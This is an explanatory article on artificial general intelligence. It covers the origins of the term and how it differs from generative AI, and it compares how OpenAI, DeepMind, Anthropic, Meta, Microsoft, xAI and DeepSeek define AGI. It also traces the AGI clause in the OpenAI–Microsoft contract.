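# Artificial general intelligence as a goal of AI developers, and how it differs from generative AI

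## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Several of the largest AI developers call it their goal. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, suggested that its new Astra model had reached AGI or come very close, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code using patterns learned from existing examples. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best people or groups of experts at nearly all tasks.

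"Generative" and "general" sound alike, and O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, warned newspaper readers not to confuse them. "Generative" describes what a system produces, and "general" describes how many kinds of task it can do. A program that only composes piano music is generative but narrow, and a chess engine is neither generative nor general. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and often trained further for other purposes. ChatGPT is both generative and fairly general, because the text it produces can be an essay, a translation or a computer program.

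A generative AI system with enough breadth and skill could also count as an AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind split general intelligence into ten faculties, including generation, reasoning, learning and memory. They define generation as the ability to produce an output, such as a sentence or a mouse click, and treat working out which output is worth producing as a separate ability.

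### Where "AGI" came from

Two sets of people came up with the phrase independently, for different purposes. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would let rival states multiply their arsenals within days, giving each a reason to strike first. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared that they could replace people in jobs as different as running a mine and planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. He thought replacing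 people would remove a restraint on war, because people tire and sometimes refuse to fight.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

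Goertzel did not much love the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but he thought the alternatives were worse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a poor description of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer could really have a mind. One advantage of "general" was that it recalled the g factor, the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests, though Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

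Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the name to "christen" a previously unnamed body of work in the resulting book, *Artificial general intelligence*. Most of their colleagues were building what they called narrow AI, meaning programs for one specialty such as chess or medical diagnosis. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that other researchers regarded work on general intelligence rather like work on a perpetual motion machine. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told O'Brien that people used the G to signal that they wanted to build a thinking machine and not just tools.

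In the book, Pennachin and Goertzel required more than breadth. Their AGI would have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", as well as worries and feelings of its own. It would also learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built, using earlier experience to improve at new types of problem as it met them. Later definitions have largely dropped the requirement for worries and feelings, but the emphasis on learning has lasted better. A machine that did every job well when released but never improved would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition, but would not meet theirs.

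### How "generative AI" became the everyday name

"Generative" comes from statistics and machine learning. A generative model learns the patterns in a collection of examples well enough to produce new ones, whereas a classifier only sorts examples, for instance into photographs with and without a cat. The word appears in the name of generative adversarial networks, an influential image-making technique from 2014, and it is the G in OpenAI's GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models, which date from 2018. Few people outside the field used the term until 2022, when image tools such as Stable Diffusion, and then ChatGPT, reached the public within months of each other. Journalists and companies wanted one label for software that produced text or images, and "generative AI" covered both.

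The term "generative AI" is slightly awkward now that the models it describes also search the web and operate computers. Strictly speaking, it still applies, because the models do these things by generating text commands that other software carries out. But the term can suggest a tool that only produces documents, which leaves out much of what these systems do.

### Three scales that people run together

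Arguments about AGI tend to mix three measurements, though a system can be high on one and low on the others. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how much the system decides and does without a person directing or approving each step.

The best-known attempt to distinguish the terms is "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper. It classifies systems as narrow or general and grades their performance from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and "Expert" (at least the 90th), up to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). To earn a level, a general system must reach it on most tasks. As of September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT Competent at writing short essays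 and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore classed it as "Emerging AGI".

Not everyone accepts that the definition of AGI should include performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI because they could handle an open-ended range of requests, including many they hadn't been trained for. Morris and colleagues replied that a definition must measure performance as well as generality, since a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but isn't reliably correct is general without being skilled enough. The two sides largely agree on what the models could do, so no experiment will settle their dispute over whether generality alone makes a system AGI.

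A system's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose against that of fluent writers. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system could do better at tax law than the median adult in that sample and still do much worse than the median tax lawyer.

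In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the crude split between narrow and general with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they objected to treating generality as a property that a system either has or lacks. They also rate autonomy on a separate six-level scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, the system can act only as its user dictates. At "partial autonomy", it performs a range of tasks while the user stays ready to take over. At "high autonomy", it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and at the highest level it needs no oversight.

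Four familiar kinds of system come out very differently. The placements are rough.

| System | Generality | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | Far faster and more accurate than any person | None; the user presses every key |
| Chess engine | One game | Better than the world champion | Chooses its own moves, inside the game |
| Chatbot of 2023 | Almost anything in text | Near an unskilled person on most tasks, better on a few | Low; it replies and waits |
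| Coding agent of 2026 | Software, and much other work done on a computer | Strong on much professional programming, uneven elsewhere | Moderate to high, depending on its permissions |

A system can perform very well without being general. Musser calls the calculator superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues list calculator software under "No AI" because their grid is for grading artificial intelligence, and they don't count calculators as AI, however well they do arithmetic.

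The last column, autonomy, is the difficult one for the coding agent. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again in pursuit of a task. If a programmer approves each command, the agent has at most partial autonomy. If she lets it work overnight and reads the result in the morning, it has a good deal more, although the model is the same. Autonomy therefore depends partly on what the system can do and partly on what people allow it to do. This is a good reason to leave it out of the definition of AGI, as Morris and colleagues do, though the 2007 book and OpenAI's charter both include it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that every gain in autonomy reduces outside control, and they do not consider full autonomy a desirable goal for any system whose power is not tightly limited.

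In ordinary use, the distinctions between these terms blur. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. In O'Brien's article, however, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reserves "AGI" for AI at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for AGIs that are better than humans. This is a lower bar for superintelligence than being well beyond the best experts. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable.

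### The model and the system around it

Another distinction affects almost every number that people cite as progress towards AGI. A model consists of its weights and the procedure for calculating with them. The weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed when the model is used. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text that are often parts of words. It can take into account only a limited stretch of text and other input at once, called its context window. The model can use only information that is in its weights or its context window.

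A model alone cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, manages its context and carries out its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as a set of three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. $C_h$ selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history given to the model, $U_h$ carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and $T_h$ ends the run. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness, so any test score depends on both.

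The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the same weights, scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in the company's own, Claude Code, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. Researchers routinely present differences of two to four points as advances in the model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations and found that the ranking of the models reversed from one harness to another, so a reader can't correct for the effect by assuming that a harness flatters every model equally. They also found that a developer's own harness was not reliably the best for its model.

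Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which one harness went from 19.1% to 73.4% after researchers replaced a minimal adapter, the code connecting it to the benchmark, with a full one, which is closer to fixing a faulty connection than to improving an agent. Scores also change when researchers rerun the same model in the same harness, and earlier comparisons had not checked whether switching harnesses changed them any more than that. The paper did check, and it found real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, including a 14-point lead over two runs with one DeepSeek model, but no harness was consistently ahead. A gap of five or six points from single runs could well be noise.

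Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. They acknowledge that a model can then seem more intelligent even though only the software around it has improved. This is a bigger problem when a test is meant to isolate one ability. For example, if researchers test a system's memory for historical events while it can search the internet, they could learn from a perfect score that it searches well, but they would learn nothing about its memory.

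## What developers say they are building

Since 2018, OpenAI has defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek describe their goals in similar-sounding language, but the people they compare their systems with range from a median adult to Albert Einstein, and some of these companies have never published a standard.

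Developers' definitions of AGI differ on which people the system has to match or beat, which tasks count, and whether it must act autonomously. They also differ on whether it must actually be doing the work or only be able to, and on who decides whether it qualifies.

### OpenAI and paid work

"Humans", in the charter, could mean the average person or the people who do each job for a living. The second reading is more natural, since a firm choosing between a system and an accountant would compare the system with accountants, not with the average person. Morris and colleagues, who review nine definitions in "Levels of AGI", read the charter even more strictly. They match it to the second-highest level of their scale, where a system performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. They do not explain why, and a system that beat the typical worker in most jobs would also seem to fit the wording.

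The tasks are those that people pay for. Morris and colleagues see some merit in this because money provides a measure, but they point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. In September 2026, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a broader objection, telling Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Nursing one's own father, for example, takes much the same skills as nursing a stranger in a care home but is usually unpaid.

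The charter does not exclude manual work either, and many people earn their living by lifting, cooking, driving and repairing things. Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include such work. That sign is weaker now, because Sources' *Trailer* for a September 2026 interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed robots among the topics.

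OpenAI is unusual in including autonomy in its definition of AGI. Taken literally, this means people outside the company can affect whether a system is AGI. For example, if the law required a doctor to approve every prescription, a system that prescribed better than any doctor would still not be highly autonomous at medicine. The definition is less clear about whether the system has to be in use. Morris and colleagues think an economic definition implies that it does, because work produces value only when someone does it, but "outperform" could also describe results in a trial.

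OpenAI's charter doesn't specify who decides whether a system is AGI, although one of the company's promises depends on that judgment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would have to estimate that chance and decide whether the rival's values qualified. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

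OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't mention autonomy or economic value, so a system could meet one of OpenAI's definitions without meeting the other. Johnson responded by asking which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, and with what tools or memory.

### Google DeepMind's grid

Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan to "Solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. He described the pitch at Stanford in 2026 and recalled that people were quite confused (McDowell, 2026). The plan gave no way to tell when the first step was complete. In 2023, researchers at the company, by then called Google DeepMind, offered one in "Levels of AGI".

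| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa | None yet |
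| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be ASI |

The ratings date from 2023. In a September 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not rate any newer systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of around 2024 were still only Emerging on this scale.

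To rate a system, testers would in principle choose a wide set of cognitive tasks and, for each one, work out the system's percentile among adults who have the necessary skill. The system reaches a level if its percentile is at or above that level's threshold on most of the tasks.

A system's rating can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on two and the 20th on two. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, Competent if it means 80%, and Emerging if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues write in their main text that passing a majority of the tasks is enough. In a footnote, they write that the share will probably be "a very high percentage", though less than 100%, but they decline to set a number.

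They are clearer on most of the five questions. They compare a system with skilled adults and limit the tasks to cognitive ones, including what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They say the ability to do physical work makes a system more general, but they don't require it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that definitions of AGI commonly leave out physical work because it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

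Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, and a system needs only the ability to do the tasks to count as AGI. A developer could therefore have an AGI that it never released because of legal or safety concerns. But ability is hard to separate completely from performance in practice. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people can, but added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best results.

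They propose no benchmark, but say a good one would be broad, close to tasks that people value in real life, and open to new tasks as testers think of them. Refuting a claim should be easier than establishing one, since critics need only find several things that people can typically do and the system can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits competing definitions, rates the grid highly for making generality and autonomy explicit. It also notes that a laboratory wrote the grid and remains linked to choosing benchmarks, certifying systems and making any later revisions, with no fixed procedure for changing the levels. Burnell and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, have since begun to supply the missing tests.

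DeepMind's researchers do not always use the grid's standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and cites the grid's Competent level as its source. But the Competent level is the median among adults who already have the skill. The median person speaks no Portuguese, so a system that cannot translate Portuguese would meet the paper's standard for that task but not the grid's. Shane Legg is an author of both this paper and the one that introduced the grid.

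### Hassabis's test and forecast

Hassabis himself sets a much higher bar. He wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind that performs consistently across them, whereas current systems are very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He also insists on original thought, and in February 2026 he proposed what is now known as the Einstein test. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a developer would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901, and the AI would have to derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, his explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion, and $E = mc^2$.

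Developers could not run this test on any chatbot now on the market, because models trained on the modern internet have already been exposed to relativity. They would have to train a new model from scratch on texts written before the theory, of which there are far fewer. The test would therefore evaluate a training method more than a product, and a failure might show only that there was too little training text. A success would be remarkable, but it would not demonstrate breadth, because a model that discovered relativity might still be very bad at everyday tasks such as planning a wedding.

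Nearly every human would also fail Hassabis's test. He seems to be comparing the machine with the best that human minds have ever done, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with a typical person. Hassabis has also distinguished between proving a conjecture and thinking of one worth proving, and has asked whether a system could invent Go and not just win at it. This distinction matters more now that AI systems are good at proofs. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A result like that is a serious achievement, but it answers a question people had already posed.

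Despite the high bar, Hassabis expects AGI soon, and he has repeatedly shortened his forecast. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the changes. According to 程, he had long said five to ten years. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029.

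澎湃新闻 links the latest change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also leads. Isomorphic reported in February that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. If this influenced him, it is rather weak evidence for AGI, since predicting binding is a narrow skill. It is also unclear whether he expects any system to pass the Einstein test by his date.

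### DeepMind on superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues focus mostly on what comes after AGI. They reserve "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually every task. This is stricter than the top row of the grid, where a system has to beat every individual but not every organisation. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, perhaps in a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and with no limit on their tools, the experts could build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

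A system that performed at expert level in all areas would fall somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI. They accept that it would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, which seems reasonable because no single person is an expert at everything.

They base these informal descriptions on a mathematical measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the authors, published in 2007:

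$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under test, and $\mu$ ranges over every environment, with its tasks and rewards, that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the system's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. The system is not told at the start which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to score well.

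No one can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues don't try to, but use the measure to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so the precise thresholds for AGI and ASI are not very important. That seems fair for a study of where AI may go over decades, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to decide whether a particular model qualifies.

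### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he called imprecise and associated with science-fiction baggage in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. It would have the same tools as a person working remotely, including a keyboard, a mouse and internet access, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification as needed. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also imagined millions of copies running at once, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

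The old difficulties remain under the new name, since "most relevant fields" is about as vague as "most economically valuable work". But unlike OpenAI's charter, the new definition specifies which people the system has to outperform, namely Nobel Prize winners. According to 程, Amodei expects the turning point in 2026 or 2027.

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta was working towards general intelligence, and admitted that he did not have a "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote the admission as evidence that the term is empty. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing about "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its user deeply and helps with that person's goals. He contrasted it with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. His description does not require the AI to outperform people, and the customer is the obvious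 judge of whether it succeeds.

Microsoft's leaders have proposed different goals and tests for advanced AI. Before joining the company in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing for what he called artificial capable intelligence by seeing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the use of a long, many-step task in the real world but worry about building systems that aim only at profit. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a different goal, "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. He treats the high degree of autonomy that OpenAI includes in its goal as something to avoid. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said earlier that year that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were only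 gaming benchmarks, and that he would look for economic growth of about 10% a year instead.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. He tends to compare AGI with the smartest human, and his predicted dates for it have moved later. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person within about two years. In 2026, 程 reports, he was predicting it for that year or the next.

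DeepSeek's motto is to unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He said DeepSeek was concentrating on mathematics and programming as a route to AGI because, as in Go, a computer can check the answers, so a system may be able to reach a high level by teaching itself. He did not define AGI, and his reasoning does not explain how anyone would recognise it.

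| Whose standard | People to match or beat | Tasks that count | Autonomy | Must it be in use? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most paid work | Required | Unclear | Nobody named |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning | Graded separately | No | Nobody named; DeepMind can revise the levels |
| Hassabis | The best human minds | All cognitive abilities | No hints allowed in the Einstein test | No | Nobody named |
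| Amodei, Anthropic | Nobel Prize winners | Most intellectual fields | Required, for days or weeks | No | Nobody named |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | None | Whatever the user wants to do | Not stated | In effect, yes | In effect, the user |
| Suleyman, Microsoft (2025) | Not stated | Particular problems | Limited on purpose | Not stated | Nobody named |
| Musk, xAI | The smartest person | Not stated | Not stated | No | Nobody named |
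| Liang, DeepSeek | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody named |

### One system under every definition

A hypothetical AI system works on a computer without help. It prepares accounts, writes and tests software, and drafts contracts, each as well as someone in the top tenth of the profession. It has no body, and after training it keeps nothing it learns from one task to the next. This example is simplified but not far-fetched in 2026.

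The system might or might not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. It is autonomous and outperforms most people who do computer work, but whether that work amounts to "most" economically valuable work depends on how one counts. Office jobs tend to pay more than manual ones, so the system would do better on a count by wages than on a count by workers. The charter doesn't require a system to learn, but many jobs do. A new bookkeeper may be slower than the system on her first day, but after a year she knows which customers always pay late and why the last software upgrade went wrong. Whether the system outperforms people could therefore depend on how long the comparison lasts.

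On DeepMind's grid, the system's lack of a body doesn't matter, but its lack of lasting learning might. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. Yet they rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI even though its skills did not lastingly improve with use, so they evidently counted what a model can learn within a conversation. By that standard, the system could be an Expert AGI if it does as well on most other cognitive tasks, but it lacks something essential if learning has to last. Morris and colleagues leave open whether any tasks should be compulsory.

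Genewein and colleagues would probably call this system an AGI, since it performs at the level of the top tenth of a profession, well above the median human. It would not be an ASI. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, but copying this system would not obviously help, because the copies would not retain their results. A research field with tens of thousands of members makes a lot of progress in ten years by building on its own results.

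Hassabis would presumably say no, because he requires AGI to do everything the human mind can do, and people keep what they learn. Amodei would also say no, because he requires more than ordinary expertise, though not a body or lasting learning. If the developer improved the system until it outdid Nobel Prize winners, Amodei could call it powerful AI while Hassabis still would not call it AGI. Musk's standard is like Amodei's in this respect.

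The system's forgetting would almost disqualify it for Zuckerberg's purposes, since an assistant can hardly know its user deeply if it starts over each morning. Whether it passes Suleyman's million-dollar test might depend on whether several months of trading count as one task or as hundreds. Nadella would wait for the economic growth figures before judging it, and Liang has given no criterion to test it against.

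A headline announcing that this system was AGI would therefore be true by one DeepMind standard and false by another.

### Whether the term still has a use

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been distancing himself from the term AGI. In the summer of 2025 he called it "not a super-useful term" on CNBC, according to Fortune (2025). He later said on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that", Windows Central reports. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, so he may have meant that the field had never agreed on a definition.

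Sam Altman's best-known remark, that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", comes from the first episode of the Sources podcast, which its host had announced for 1 September 2026, two days before the release of Astra. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* lists reaching AGI among the episode's subjects, but only paying subscribers can hear the full recording, so most people will have met the remark second-hand. Information Age's report gives context that makes it less dismissive than it sounds. Altman also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and think they had reached it. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance, because people at OpenAI think more in terms of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". He was objecting to giving one point on that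 ramp a name, without denying that the technology was near.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed with him about the marketing, but told Information Age that the term is not so meaningless to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, had made a harsher version of this charge in June 2025. They argue that "AGI" is vague and refers to no particular imminent technology, and that its definitions mainly suit the finances of the people who offer them or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They say the promise of AGI also serves political ends, and that it helped to motivate both Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure programme that Altman and others announced with President Trump in January 2025, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives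 passed and the Senate later removed. They see talk of future abundance as a cover for abandoning the present social contract, and they advise readers to ask what problems people who invoke AGI want to hide.

A definition of AGI can be both self-serving and precise, so the two halves of Hanna and Bender's charge do not fit together perfectly. Their best example of a self-serving definition comes from a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. That figure has little to do with intelligence, but they concede that it is much better defined than the alternatives. DeepMind's grid also came from an interested party, but its main weakness is that it is incomplete. Hanna and Bender also described ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That part of their case has weakened, because systems that still produce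 their output this way now fill in forms, work through spreadsheets and write software. The mechanism is therefore a poor guide to the range of tasks a system can do.

One reply to the complaint about vagueness is that people can tell when a goal is far off even if they can't say exactly where it begins. For example, it is easy to tell a six-year-old from an adult, but hard to name the day on which someone grew up. In 2005, researchers could likewise see that a chess program was not AGI, whichever definition they used. The choice of definition began to matter only when there were systems that met some definitions and not others.

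This reply seems right as a defence of AGI as a long-term research goal. It is much less useful to a company that wants to announce that it has built AGI, because it is unclear whether systems near the threshold count as AGI, and the company can pick whichever definition its system meets. The reply also does not answer the accusation of self-interest.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Different problems need different abilities, she argues, and some of these conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same changeable minds make them poor long-term planners. If machines face similar conflicts, no single system may ever be best at everything, which would be a problem for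 Hassabis's definition and for most accounts of ASI. It would be less of a problem for the grid, because Morris and colleagues count the tasks that a system does well and do not need a single general faculty behind them.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers give up AGI as their overall aim. The sample definitions it collects set different standards. One, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, requires flexibility, along with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. Another requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Researchers can manage these differences by stating which definition they mean, but legislators have less flexibility. Pei Wang told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

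## How AGI worked as a term in a contract

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included terms that would limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. The companies changed how they defined AGI, who would decide whether OpenAI had reached it, and what would happen then. They published only some of the terms, and the rest became public through news reports and a lawsuit.

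### The original limit

OpenAI began as a non-profit but soon needed far more money for computing than it could raise that way. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing power in exchange for access to the technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, identifies this phrase as the first public trace of the AGI limit.

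In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation of what "pre-AGI" meant for Microsoft: an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The intellectual property (IP) was mainly the models and the methods for making them. OpenAI's non-profit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI. The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter. The exclusion therefore depended on a level of capability, and the board had no more precise test for it than the charter provides.

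Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. OpenAI's wording excluded the AGI system but apparently let Microsoft keep its licences for earlier models. Willison describes a harsher clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. If only OpenAI's wording applied, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on older models while competitors gradually overtook them. Under the harsher clause, it might have had to rebuild those products with someone else's models.

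Either way, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. The arrangement made some sense, since a charity that hoped to share AGI with all of humanity would not want to owe it to one corporate customer. But OpenAI's board would have been deciding whether AGI had been reached when OpenAI had a very large financial interest in the answer. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined the board handing investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye", leaving them with no legal recourse.

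### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profit that its first investors, including Microsoft, could claim under their agreements. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, that total was about $100 billion.

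Summaries of this report often left out part of it. Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* says OpenAI's systems must actually generate the profits, whereas the reported wording concerns what they could generate. The Decoder adds that the profit condition was added to the older one, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

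The Musk trial later suggested where the $100 billion figure came from. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment in OpenAI, about seven times the $13 billion it had put in. That target probably accounts for most of the $100 billion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, remarked in court that this was "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the figure could equally have been zero or negative.

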